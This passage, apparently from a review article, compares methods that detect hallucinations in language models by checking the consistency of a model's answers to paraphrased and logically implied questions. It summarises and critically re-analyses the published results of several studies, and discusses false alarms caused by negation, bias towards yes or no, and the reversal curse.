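*Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) describes MetaQA, which turns a model's answer into statements that the model must accept or reject if the answer is right. Suppose a model answers that baseball is the most popular sport in Japan. MetaQA has the same model write several sentences that mean the same and several that mean the opposite, such as "Baseball is not the most popular sport in Japan". It then prompts the model separately to judge whether each sentence is true.

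The model may reply "yes", "no" or "not sure". An expected reply scores 0, an unexpected one scores 1, and "not sure" scores 0.5. MetaQA rejects the answer if the average score is at least 0.5.

The researchers tested MetaQA on 1,582 questions from TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), HotpotQA (questions that combine facts) and FreshQA (facts that change over time). With GPT-4o, MetaQA had an average precision of 69.9% and recall of 50.4%, compared with 62.5% and 30.6% for SelfCheckGPT. It also had higher recall than SelfCheckGPT with GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Mistral.

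The paper also reports that MetaQA has higher precision for all four models, but its own figures for GPT-3.5 average 61.5% for MetaQA and 65.4% for SelfCheckGPT. The last two columns of this table can be calculated from the precision, the recall and the share of answers that were wrong.

| Model and collection | Method | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
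| GPT-4o, TruthfulQA | MetaQA | 73.9% | 45.9% | 4% | 13 |
| GPT-4o, TruthfulQA | SelfCheckGPT | 61.5% | 21.6% | 3% | 7.3 |
| GPT-4o, HotpotQA | MetaQA | 75.8% | 58.1% | 7% | 8.1 |
| GPT-4o, HotpotQA | SelfCheckGPT | 69.0% | 46.5% | 8% | 5.7 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | MetaQA | 70.8% | 72.7% | 37% | 2.0 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | SelfCheckGPT | 84.4% | 59.1% | 13% | 4.4 |

With GPT-4o, a rejection by MetaQA was better evidence of an error than a rejection by SelfCheckGPT. With GPT-3.5 on HotpotQA it was much worse evidence, because MetaQA rejected more than a third of the correct answers. A weak model that has to judge ten sentences gets some of them wrong even when its original answer was right.

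MetaQA's sentences are all paraphrases or negations and don't cover different facts, so the study provides no evidence about implied questions like the one about the 2010 Open. Rewording may not explain MetaQA's gain over SelfCheckGPT, because the task also differs. SelfCheckGPT has the model answer the question again, while MetaQA has it judge a finished statement.

In one published example, a model answers that humans use about 10% of their brains. It mostly repeats this when asked again, as in SelfCheckGPT, but rejects all of MetaQA's paraphrases. It might well have rejected the original sentence too if asked whether it was true. The study didn't test this, and it doesn't report results for paraphrases and negations separately.

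SelfCheckGPT may also have been at a disadvantage. Yang and colleagues report setting the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to 0.1 in all experiments, but they also report that SelfCheckGPT worked best at 0.5 in preliminary tests. If they ran it at 0.1, the samples would have been nearly identical, and SelfCheckGPT detects errors only through differences between samples.

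### Inferring the truth from a tree of premises

Belief tree propagation does use other facts. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM Hallucination Detection via Belief Tree Propagation*, start from the claim and have a model write related statements in one of three ways:

- Decomposition splits a claim with several parts into separate statements.
- The model can also write premises, which are reasons why the claim is true or reasons why it is false.
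- For correction, the model turns the claim into a question, answers it five times, and rewrites the claim to fit each answer.

The system can then expand some of the new statements in the same way, to a second level. A natural language inference classifier labels how each premise or correction relates to the statement above it. The system also records the probability that the model assigns to "True" for each statement except corrections, which the system treats as affirmed.

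BeliefBank's solver had to mark each statement true or false. The belief tree instead treats the model's confidence as a noisy measurement of a statement's unobserved truth value. To estimate the noise, the researchers recorded GPT-3.5's confidence in statements already labeled true or false. Confidence was at least 0.9 for 65% of the true statements and 32% of the false ones, and below 0.2 for 12% of the true statements and 30% of the false ones.

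These figures are enough to do the inference by hand. The system starts at even odds that the claim is true. If the model's confidence in the claim is 0.95, the odds become 65 to 32, a probability of about 67%.

Suppose that a related statement follows from the claim and the model's confidence in it is only 0.1. If the claim is true, the consequence is too, and the chance of such low confidence is 12%. If the claim is false, the system treats the consequence as equally likely to be true or false, so the chance is 21%, the average of 12% for a true consequence and 30% for a false one. The low confidence therefore multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 12 ÷ 21, or 0.57, lowering its probability to about 54%.

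This agrees with the formula given earlier for an implied question. With *d* at 50%, *k* at 30% and *e* at 12%, the likelihood ratio for a conflict is 1.75, and 1 ÷ 1.75 is 0.57. One denied consequence is weak evidence here because GPT-3.5's confidence is only weakly related to whether its answers are true, and because the system has no information on whether the consequence would expose the error.

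The other relations work the same way. In the table, "affirms" means a confidence of at least 0.9 and "denies" means a confidence below 0.2. The researchers tuned separate values for corrections, and these values give corrections more weight.

| Model's response | Odds that the claim is true change by a factor of |
|---|---|
| Affirms a premise that implies the claim | 1.5 |
| Affirms a consequence of the claim | 1.3 |
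| Affirms a premise that contradicts the claim | 0.66 |
| Denies a consequence of the claim | 0.57 |
| Answers the question again and agrees with the claim | 4 |
| Answers the question again and contradicts the claim | 0.4 |

If a statement has others beneath it, the system combines those first and passes the result upwards until it reaches the claim. Parts of a decomposed claim need a different rule, because the claim is true only if every part is. Multiplying the factors assumes the model's mistakes are independent given whether the claim is true, so a misconception that appears in three premises counts three times.

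The table below gives the AUROC with GPT-3.5 Turbo on three collections. Wikibio-GPT3 has biographies, while FELM-Science and FactCheckGPT have many statements about science.

| Method | Wikibio-GPT3 | FELM-Science | FactCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "True" for the claim | 0.731 | 0.755 | 0.760 |
| Reasoning before a verdict | 0.713 | 0.563 | 0.665 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.708 | 0.591 | 0.563 |
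| SelfCheckGPT | 0.826 | 0.774 | 0.749 |
| Belief tree | 0.807 | 0.791 | 0.794 |

The belief tree was best on the two science collections, and SelfCheckGPT was best on biographies. With Llama 3 8B, the tree again scored below SelfCheckGPT on biographies, tied with it on FELM-Science and led by 0.014 on FactCheckGPT. The tree's largest AUROC lead over the best rival was 0.034. The abstract reports an improvement of 3% to 9%, but that range also covers a second measure.

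Asking GPT-3.5 directly whether a claim is true performed nearly as well as the belief tree with a tiny fraction of the computation. The maieutic system of Jung and colleagues, which also builds a tree of reasons, did worse than asking directly. Its F1 on FELM-Science was 27.2, compared with 42.1 for the probability of "True" and 56.5 for the belief tree. Its prompts were written for another dataset, CREAK, which may explain part of the gap.

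Hou and colleagues also ran the tree on FELM-Science with one kind of statement at a time, which separates logical implication from repeated answering.

| Statements in the tree | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None (probability of "True" for the claim) | 0.755 |
| Decomposition only | 0.679 |
| Premises only | 0.702 |
| Corrections only | 0.774 |
| All three | 0.791 |

Premises are the closest thing here to implied questions, and using them alone detected errors less well than asking about the claim directly. A likely cause is that the system asks the model whether the statement is true and collects reasons only for that verdict, so a model that has the fact wrong will usually write reasons that support the mistake.

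Corrections, which ask the model the original question again, account for about half of the total gain by themselves. Premises and decomposition may still help when combined with corrections, since the full tree did best, but they add at most 0.017 on one collection.

Most of the claims in these tests came from models other than the one checking them. In a smaller test, Llama 3 8B checked biographies it had written. The tree had an AUROC of 0.765, while CCP, a token-probability method, had 0.758 and did better on the second measure. The tree therefore added very little where token probabilities were available.

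### Arguing for and against the claim

*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) combines a token-probability signal, called certainty, with a check for contradictions, called consistency. Certainty is the gap between the probabilities that the model gives to "True" and "False" as a verdict on the claim. To measure consistency, the model writes several explanations assuming the claim is true and several assuming it is false. A classifier then estimates how strongly the two explanations in each opposing pair contradict each other.

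A model that has learned the correct answer may give it even when told to assume something else. If it is told to assume that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it replies that the capital is Canberra, and it gives the same reply when told to assume that Sydney is not the capital. The two explanations agree, so consistency is high. A model that hasn't learned the capital is more likely to argue for whichever assumption it is given. But a model that follows instructions closely could do that even if it has learned the answer, and the low consistency would then wrongly suggest that it hasn't.

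The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on three collections of claims. They measured *calibration error*, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. If a model is right about 60% of the claims to which it gives 80% confidence, the error for that group is 20 points. These are unweighted averages over all 15 pairings of model and collection:

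| Signal | Average calibration error (points) |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 33.9 |
| Certainty | 32.1 |
| Consistency | 23.1 |
| Certainty and consistency combined | 23.0 |

In the paper's table, consistency alone has the lowest error in nine of the 15 pairings and the combination of consistency and certainty in five, although the paper says the combination has the lowest error in nearly all settings. Certainty added almost nothing on average, so the improvement over stated confidence came from the contradiction check.

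A signal can have a low calibration error and still be a poor detector. If a model is right about 70% of claims, a signal that returned 70% for every claim would have no calibration error, but it wouldn't distinguish false claims from true ones. The paper also plots how well the signals separate right verdicts from wrong ones. By that measure, the combination did better than stated confidence, except with GPT-4o on one collection.

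Wang and colleagues then use the two signals to decide when to search the web. With GPT-4o on HoVER, a collection of claims that combine several facts, their system reached an F1 of 0.76 on false claims, compared with 0.66 for FIRE, a system that uses stated confidence to decide when to search. Both figures depend partly on what the searches found, so they don't measure how many false claims the contradictions alone would catch. The study supports looking for contradictions in a model's reasoning, but it doesn't test logical implication separately, because the explanations don't have to follow from the claim.

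### Answering the question in steps

The best evidence for using implied questions to detect errors comes from *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). In this study, a model answers a question that needs more than one fact, first directly and then in steps. If the two final answers differ, the system rejects the direct answer and replies "I don't know".

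For example, when asked in what year work began on the second-longest road tunnel in the world, GPT-5.1 answered 2002. When it worked in steps, it named the Yamate Tunnel in Tokyo and then gave 1992, which matches the reference answer. The claim that work on the second-longest tunnel began in 2002, combined with the bridging fact that this tunnel is the Yamate Tunnel, implies that work on the Yamate Tunnel began in 2002. This contradicts the model's own answer of 1992.

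In one version, the model sees all the steps in a single prompt. In the other, it answers each step in a separate call, without seeing the original question or the other steps. People checked every set of steps by hand, so a disagreement means at least one of the model's answers is wrong, unless the model that compares the answers made a mistake.

The test covered 1,433 questions from six collections and nine models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are much newer than any model in the cross-examination study. The table shows the AUROC for GPT-5.1, using the version with all the steps in one prompt. The last column shows the results of rejecting an answer if either method rejects it.

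| Collection | Wrong answers | "Are you sure?" | Disagreement | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mintaka | 14% | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Bamboogle | 15% | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| HotpotQA | 26% | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| FRAMES | 28% | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| CRAG | 35% | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| MuSiQue | 46% | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Combining the disagreement check with the question "Are you sure?" detected errors better than the question alone in all six collections. The two methods catch different errors. On CRAG, GPT-5.1 often gave the same wrong answer both ways, so disagreement found only 40% of its errors, but its replies to "Are you sure?" sometimes expressed doubt.

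The published precision and recall are enough to calculate a likelihood ratio for disagreement on four of the collections: about 33 on Bamboogle, 13 on Mintaka, 5 on FRAMES and 3.5 on MuSiQue. The Bamboogle figure rests on roughly two false alarms, so it could easily be far off. As in the cross-examination study, disagreement is weaker evidence of an error where the model makes more mistakes.

Some of the gain may come just from answering twice. To test this, Madhwal and colleagues sampled seven direct answers and counted how many agreed. In one comparison, the system abstained only if no answer appeared at least four times. This rule caught very few errors, but it is lenient, because a model can give the same wrong answer five times out of seven and still pass. The fairer comparison uses the full count of agreeing answers, averaged here over Bamboogle, FRAMES and MuSiQue.

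| Model | Repeated sampling (AUROC) | Disagreement (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.73 |

Disagreement detected errors better than repeated sampling with three models, but repeated sampling was slightly better with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the four. Repeated sampling has some advantage in AUROC because it produces a graded count rather than a single yes-or-no verdict. However, disagreement benefited from prepared steps that told the three smaller models how to solve the problem. These steps raised Llama's accuracy on Bamboogle from 45.5% to 72.4%, so for the smaller models, the method partly compared the first answer with a better-informed one. Gemini gained much less from the steps, which makes its result a cleaner test of implied questions against extra sampling, and implied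 questions had no advantage in that test.

An examiner without prepared steps would have to write them. Qwen2.5 72B produced valid steps for 103 of 120 questions that the researchers checked by hand. The researchers didn't repeat the error-detection test with the model's steps, so the effect of the faulty ones is unknown.

Both answers can also be wrong when they disagree. GPT-5.1 gave the area of Lahore as 159 square kilometres directly and 1,772 in steps, when the reference answer was 310. The paper reports that both answers were wrong in 67% of disagreements for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but this is probably too high. The percentages for GPT-5.1 fit a total of about 449 questions, while its agreement rates imply only about 282 disagreements, so the 67% seems to include questions where both methods gave the same wrong answer. Without those, both answers were wrong in roughly half of GPT-5.1's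 disagreements.

### Consistent forecasters and accurate forecasters

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) examines whether forecasting models that break the rules of probability more often are also less accurate. Suppose a model gives a team a 60% chance of reaching a final and a 50% chance of winning the final if it gets there. To be consistent, the model must give the team a 30% chance of doing both. If it gives 40% instead, a bettor could guarantee a profit by betting against its forecasts. The size of that profit measures the inconsistency.

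The study compares violations of this rule with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Across forecasters, violations of it and of a longer version with three events correlated strongly with worse Brier scores. Other rules tracked accuracy less well. These rules are logical constraints, not paraphrases, and researchers can use them to rank forecasters before the outcomes are known.

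But each point in that correlation is a whole forecaster, and a correlation across models doesn't show that conflicts can identify individual false claims. For example, one model might get 10% of its claims wrong and contradict itself on 5%, while another gets 40% wrong and contradicts itself on 20%. Consistency ranks the two models correctly, but if each model's true claims are as likely to be in conflict as its false ones, the likelihood ratio within each model is 1.

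Madhwal and colleagues found correlations of up to 0.98 between accuracy and agreement across models and collections. These correlations don't show how well agreement identifies individual errors, so their recall and precision for individual answers are better evidence. A forecaster can also be consistent but useless. For example, one that treats every match as a coin toss will give a team a 50% chance of winning one match and a 25% chance of winning two, without ever breaking the rules of probability.

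### Cost per claim

Two of the studies counted the tokens, or pieces of words, that each method used. The totals include the direct answer.

| Method | Model calls | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| *Madhwal and colleagues, average of all models* | | |
| Direct answer | 1 | 833 |
| "I don't know" with examples | 1 | 963 |
| "Are you sure?" | 2 | 1,054 |
| Disagreement, all steps in one prompt | 4 | 4,702 |
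| Disagreement, one call for each step | 6.4 | 4,912 |
| Repeated sampling, seven answers | 8 | 5,420 |
| *Yang and colleagues, GPT-4o* | | |
| Direct answer | 1 | 104 |
| MetaQA | not reported | 1,586 |
| SelfCheckGPT | not reported | 1,888 |

The two studies' totals aren't comparable because their prompts differ in length. Within each study, the total for the consistency check was slightly lower than for repeated sampling. Yang and colleagues recommend ten reworded sentences, which would mean about a dozen calls if each sentence needs its own call. A single cross-examination takes six or seven questions, and taking the majority result of three takes roughly 20.

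Hou and colleagues measured time instead of calls, and they name running time as their method's main limitation. Correcting one statement can take 11 calls: one to write the question, five to answer it and five to rewrite the statement. Correcting all three parts of a claim that splits into three can therefore take 33 calls before the system requests any confidence scores. SelfCheckGPT used 20 extra samples in the same study. The method of Wang and colleagues needs at least a verdict and an explanation for each side of the claim, and more if it compares several explanations.

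The disagreement check used about four and a half times as many tokens as asking "Are you sure?". Asking "Are you sure?" first and running the disagreement check only on the claims that pass would save few tokens, because most claims are true and most true claims pass.

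## Conflicts that arise although the claim is true

An implication check can reject a true claim because the model gets a related question wrong. For example, a model may correctly label Louis Oosthuizen, who won the 2010 Open, as South African, but then answer "no" when asked whether a South African won that tournament.

The model may have answered the question about the Open incorrectly because it never learned who won the tournament, or because it learned this but failed to connect the winner with his nationality. It may also have misinterpreted the wording, or it may tend to answer no whatever the question. An examiner who can distinguish these causes can remove some false alarms and keep the conflicts that expose real errors.

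### Missing facts and failed inferences

If the model hasn't learned who won the 2010 Open, it may answer "no" just because most winners have come from other countries. Without the bridging fact, its answers don't contradict each other.

If a model has learned who won but fails to draw the inference, the conflict is real. Researchers can test how well models combine facts by putting all the facts in the prompt, so that missing knowledge can't explain a wrong answer. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2025) uses this method with a fictional map and a family tree.

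The map had 20 places, and the model had to work out which of two places was further east or north. The researchers described the map with coordinates, with each place's position relative to one central place, or as a chain that located each place relative to the previous one. For the family tree, the model received ten relationships among 11 people and had to infer the rest. The table shows inconsistency scores, where 0 is perfect. The map scores are for east-west comparisons.

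| Model | Coordinates | Central place | Chain | Family tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 4.7 | 72.7 | 13.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 26.7 | 9.8 |
| o1-mini | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.3 | 8.8 |
| o4-mini | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.5 | 61.7 | 76.2 | 68.6 |

Some scores are above 50, which would be worse than tossing a coin if they were simple error rates, so they are more useful for comparing columns. GPT-4o made no mistakes with coordinates but did very badly with the chain. On the family tree, DeepSeek-R1 described the same person as one relative's great-grandfather and another's grandmother.

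The researchers also tested facts from memory, such as which of two items came first. They asked about every pair in a set of 20, looked for the order that best fit the answers, and counted the answers that contradicted it. On three sets of dates, DeepSeek-R1 scored between 1.1% and 9.5%, and o4-mini between 3.7% and 14.7%. The smaller models scored between 23% and 84%. A model that always answered "before" would score 100%, so some of the high scores may come from repeating one answer.

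None of the 12 models was perfectly consistent. Many also misjudged which of two American cities was further east because they compared negative longitudes, such as −82° and −91°, incorrectly. Such a model could be right about where both cities are and still get an implied question about them wrong.

### Negation

Examiners sometimes need negative questions, for example to check whether a model will say yes to anything. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, measured how well models handle them. They wrote 350 families of five questions, each made up of a base question, such as whether cats are mammals, and four logically related versions of it. A model passes a family only if it answers all five correctly.

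| Model | Base question correct | All five correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |

The last column makes errors on a single question look more likely than they are. If mistakes were independent and equally likely on every question, GPT-5.4 would need to answer about 97% of questions correctly to pass 86.6% of families. Even at that accuracy, a check that asked seven questions and rejected a claim after any conflict would reject about 18% of true claims. With GPT-5.4-mini, it would reject about 51%. Real implied questions are usually simpler than the questions in these families, so both rejection rates are probably too high.

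GPT-5.4 failed 47 families, including 25 of the 50 on nested negation. One of the questions puts three negations in front of the statement that cats are mammals, so the correct answer is no. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 passed 94% of the nested-negation families. An examiner can avoid most of this problem by not stacking negatives.

GPT-5.4-mini handled 98.7% of the questions that merely reworded the sentence in the passive voice, but only 72.4% of those that used the contrapositive. Telling it to think step by step raised the share of families it passed only slightly, from 60.3% to 61.7%.

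Reasoning also made GPT-5.4 much worse on questions about "all" and "some", where it passed 92% of families without reasoning and 20% with it. With reasoning, it wrongly replied "Cannot be determined" to 119 of these 250 questions. Such replies would lead an examiner to reject true claims if it counted every unexpected reply as a conflict, but not if it counted only denials.

### Leaning towards yes or no

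Macaw was an extreme case because it affirmed almost everything, but later models have shown a similar tendency. Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues tested two versions of Llama 2 and a small Google model, Gemma 2B, in *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2024). They supplied relevant database entries with each question so that the models didn't have to rely on memory. They also made a false version of every true statement by swapping in a different name. Llama 2 7B accepted both the true statement that the Golden Globe for best director honoured *Born on the Fourth of July* and the false one that it honoured *Chamada a Cobrar*.

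Llama 2 7B judged 71% of statements correctly on facts from the NELL database, but gave opposite answers to the true and false versions in only 44% of pairs. These figures imply that it was right about both statements in about 43% of pairs, wrong about both in 1%, and gave the same answer to both in 56%. By the same calculation, every model in the study was wrong about both statements in 1% of pairs or less on every database, so nearly all the models' mistakes came from giving both statements the same answer.

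The same tendency can make a model contradict a true claim in an implication check. Joining two facts with "and" can cause a similar problem. Llama 2 7B accepted that artistic gymnastics is played in Brazil and was a sport at the 2012 Olympics, but when asked separately, it rejected the claim that the sport is played in Brazil. Training the models on examples raised average consistency across all the tests from 74% to 88%.

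A much newer model can lean towards "no" instead. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, gave Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B short texts that each fitted exactly one of three labels. They asked whether it was true that a particular label applied, and separately whether it was true that the label did not apply. When they compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first word of the answer, the model answered "no" to both questions in 196 of 480 pairs.

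The model's bias toward yes or no depended on how its answer was read. When the model wrote out its probabilities, it gave too much weight to yes on average, and its two answers fell on the same side of 50% in 57 pairs. Removing the word "not" didn't solve the problem either, because the first-word method also gave too little probability to statements that one of the other two labels applied. The test covered judgements about texts in the prompt, so the rates may differ for facts recalled from memory.

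### Knowing a fact in one direction

A model may know a fact but fail to retrieve it when asked about it in the reverse direction. Berglund, Tong and colleagues named this the *reversal curse* in 2023. They found that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" do not automatically learn that B is A. GPT-4, for example, was much better at naming Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, than at naming her son. Similarly, a model might correctly give Oosthuizen's nationality but fail to name him when asked which South African won the Open in 2010.

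The problem persisted in 2025, as GPT-4.1 rarely supplied the missing half of a symmetric pair in the GPTKB audit. It is less clear how much of the problem remains in the newest models.

A model may also use separate processes to recall a fact and to recognise a true statement of it. The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"* reports that researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, found that Claude uses one mechanism to know that bananas are yellow and another, unconnected one to confirm that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true. Josh Batson, a researcher there, compares a model that contradicts itself to a book that praises pizza on one page and pasta on another, without the book as a whole having a preference.

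The finding may come from *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which Batson co-wrote. The paper explains what a model attends to through interactions between its internal features.

If this account is right, an examination can end up comparing answers produced by two different mechanisms. The claim that Oosthuizen is South African comes from recall, while a yes-or-no question about a South African winner relies on confirmation. The two answers can disagree even when the recalled claim is correct. An open question, such as which country the winner came from, would rely on recall both times. The account explains how a false alarm could arise, but not how often the two mechanisms disagree.

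### Models judging their own examples

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, measured a related kind of disagreement in ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They asked each model to produce something meant to meet a criterion, and then to judge whether it did. For instance, a model might list examples of a medical condition and then judge whether they are examples of it. The study covered 491 concepts in 3,951 trials.

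The table shows average agreement in the tests about examples and properties, which most resemble implied questions. A score of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

| What the model produced | Agreement, all models | Agreement, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| One valid example | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| One invalid example | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| A list of true attributes | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| A list of wrong attributes | 0.91 | 0.96 |
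| A list of true examples | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Something with a given property | 0.77 | 0.68 |

If the two answers would agree by chance 50% of the time, a score of 0.60 means that they agreed 80% of the time. In one trial, Gemini 2.5 Pro described the six-yard line in a football stadium as clearly marked and strategically important, among other things, and then denied that its example had all the attributes it had listed.

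Random variation explains only part of this. When the researchers repeated 200 trials five times each, about 92% of runs matched the most common result for that trial. Not every disagreement resembles a false alarm, because a model may produce a bad example and then correctly reject it. A model's tendency to say yes could also inflate agreement in some tests, and the researchers acknowledge they haven't separated this tendency from consistency.

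Choosing a model whose answers agree with each other more often might reduce false alarms, but it wouldn't necessarily make them more accurate. The models with higher agreement also repeated more of a set of medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. Within a single model, though, agreement on a concept didn't predict how often the model made those mistakes.

### Whether larger models are more consistent

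*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* found that, on one measure, larger models tended to fail more implied questions than smaller ones, even though larger models store more facts. The study tested models from three families on implications such as "if a Golden Retriever is a dog, it is a mammal", and on the transitive chains described earlier. The table shows the share of tests passed by the smallest and largest model in each family. Size is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, in millions (M) or billions (B).

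| Family | Sizes | Implication | Transitive chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 12B | 79.7% to 45.2% | 81.0% to 40.4% |
| Llama 3 | 1B to 8B | 68.7% to 50.0% | 52.7% to 35.2% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 82.8% to 64.1% | 76.4% to 56.4% |

The researchers didn't ask the models any questions. They supplied the start of a sentence, such as "A Golden Retriever is a", and measured how likely the model was to continue with "dog" or "mammal". They then adjusted these probabilities for the number of plausible continuations. If the adjusted probabilities are *p* for "dog" and *q* for "mammal", the probability that the implication holds is

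1 − p × (1 − q)

A model passed if its score for "if *p* then *q*", calculated as 1 − *p*(1 − *q*), was above 75%, the value when *p* and *q* are both 50%. A large model that gives "dog" 90% and "mammal" 60% would score 64% and fail, although it rates both words as more likely than not to fit. A small model that gives them 20% and 10% would score 82% and pass, because it gives the "if" part a low probability, much as a model can avoid contradictions by hedging.

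Judging by the published averages, larger models seem to give relatively more weight to the specific word. The broader conclusion was on average 0.17 more probable than the premise in the smallest Gemma model and 0.24 less probable in the largest. This may be because people write that a golden retriever is a dog far more often than that it is a mammal, and larger models have learned this pattern better.

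The results show that size alone doesn't make a model's word probabilities logically consistent. They don't show that larger models are more likely to deny a consequence when asked about it, and the researchers warn against concluding that larger models reason worse overall. All the models tested were small by current standards. Ghosh and colleagues did ask models for a verdict on each statement, and in their tests the larger Llama 2 model was generally more consistent than the smaller one.

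### Correct answers that fail related questions

A model can be very sure of a true claim and still get related facts wrong. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, tested whether such answers are less secure than correct answers whose related facts the model also knows. They collected 2,000 facts that don't change over time, 500 each from science, arts and culture, social sciences and sport. A language model drafted related questions for each fact, and an average of 7.84 per fact remained after screening and expert review. Only some of these questions covered logical consequences of the fact, while others covered prerequisites or the same general topic.

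The researchers sampled 30 answers to each main question and 10 to each related question. The neighbour-consistency score is the share of correct answers to the main question multiplied by the geometric mean of the shares for the related questions. If a model always answers the main question correctly and answers two related questions correctly 90% and 40% of the time, its score is the square root of 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.6. If the model never answers one of the related questions correctly, its score is zero.

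They then selected facts that a model had answered correctly all 30 times, and compared the 35% that scored highest with the 35% that scored lowest. They tested these answers by adding misleading context. In one test, the context came from other AI agents, which either gave a wrong answer or discussed a plausible wrong candidate. For example, if the right answer was Newton, the agents might make true statements about Leibniz. In the other test, similar material came from sources ranging in authority from friends to academic papers.

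The table shows how much accuracy fell, as a percentage of its original level.

| Model | Agents, high score | Agents, low score | Sources, high score | Sources, low score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 16.0 | 25.7 | 12.8 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3 30B | 17.6 | 28.8 | 14.6 | 24.3 |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 11.3 | 22.6 | 12.3 | 22.1 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 18.7 | 28.3 | 11.8 | 19.3 |

Low-scoring answers lost more accuracy than high-scoring ones with every model and in both tests. For Qwen3, the gap was even larger between the top and bottom 5%. When other agents supplied the context, the top 5% lost 12.3% and the bottom 5% lost 51.0%, but each group had only 36 facts. As more agents gave the wrong answer, Qwen3's accuracy fell from 76% to 60% in the low-scoring group and from 90% to 80% in the high-scoring group. The gap did not clearly grow or shrink with model size across Qwen2.5 models from 1.5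 billion to 72 billion parameters.

Having the model reconsider its answer reduced Qwen3's losses from other agents to 16.0% in the low-scoring group and 9.6% in the high-scoring group. Having the model write out its reasoning before answering was less reliable, and increased Qwen2.5's loss in the low-scoring group from 25.7% to 31.6%. The researchers also trained a model on 100 facts it had not known, teaching it to give the same answer in different contexts. Its average accuracy under pressure was 60.6%, compared with 33.4% for the better of two standard training methods.

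Every answer in the comparison started out correct, so the study separates firm correct answers from fragile ones rather than true claims from false ones. Computing the score also requires the right answers to the related questions, which someone running an implication check usually doesn't have.

The low-scoring answers are true claims that the model repeated 30 times out of 30, but it gave wrong answers about related facts. When those facts follow from the claim, the wrong answers cause false alarms in implication checks. The examiner can add to the problem by asking a leading question that names a plausible wrong candidate, because the model may then abandon a correct answer that it would have kept in a fresh session.

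### Recognising and reducing false alarms

A conflict is suspect if it disappears when the examiner rewords the question, if the model gives the expected answer to an open-ended version, or if every conflict in the examination depends on the same bridging fact. If a model denies that a South African won the 2010 Open but its answers about the rest of Oosthuizen's life fit the claim, the problem is most likely its knowledge of the tournament.

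The examiner can test the bridging fact by asking the model, in a separate session, who won the 2010 Open. If the model names Oosthuizen, the conflict is real, though the claim may still be true. If it names somebody else or can't answer, the examiner should discard the implied question and ask about something else. A question that supplies the answer, such as "Did Oosthuizen win the 2010 Open?", is a weaker test because a model that tends to answer yes will confirm it even if it couldn't have named the winner.

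To detect such a lean, the examiner can ask each yes-or-no question in both directions. For the claim that Oosthuizen is South African, the four possible pairs of replies are:

| "Did a South African win the 2010 Open?" | "Did someone from another country win the 2010 Open?" | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Record agreement with the claim |
| No | Yes | Record a conflict |
| Yes | Yes | Discard the question |
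| No | No | Discard the question |

This requires an extra call for each question and may leave few usable answers. In the Qwen3.8-27B experiment, it would have discarded about 42% of pairs with the first-word method and 12% with stated probabilities. It also doesn't help if the model consistently treats it as true that an American won, because its answers will be "no" and "yes".

The examiner has to measure the remaining false alarms, and can do so by running the whole check on a set of the model's own answers that are known to be true and counting how many it rejects. If it rejects five out of 100, the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate is about 2% to 11%, so a small set gives only a rough estimate. The answers should be as obscure as those the check will later be used on, because false-alarm rates in the cross-examination study ranged from about 3% on easy questions to 31%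 on hard ones.

Recording which question caused each rejection makes the same set more useful. If the model's answers to one type of question keep conflicting with true claims, the examiner can rewrite or drop those questions, even without knowing why the model gets them wrong.

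## False claims that pass the check

An implication check misses a false claim when the model's other answers all fit it. For example, if a model calls Louis Oosthuizen American, the check misses the error when all its other answers are consistent with his being American. How likely that is depends on where the false claim came from.

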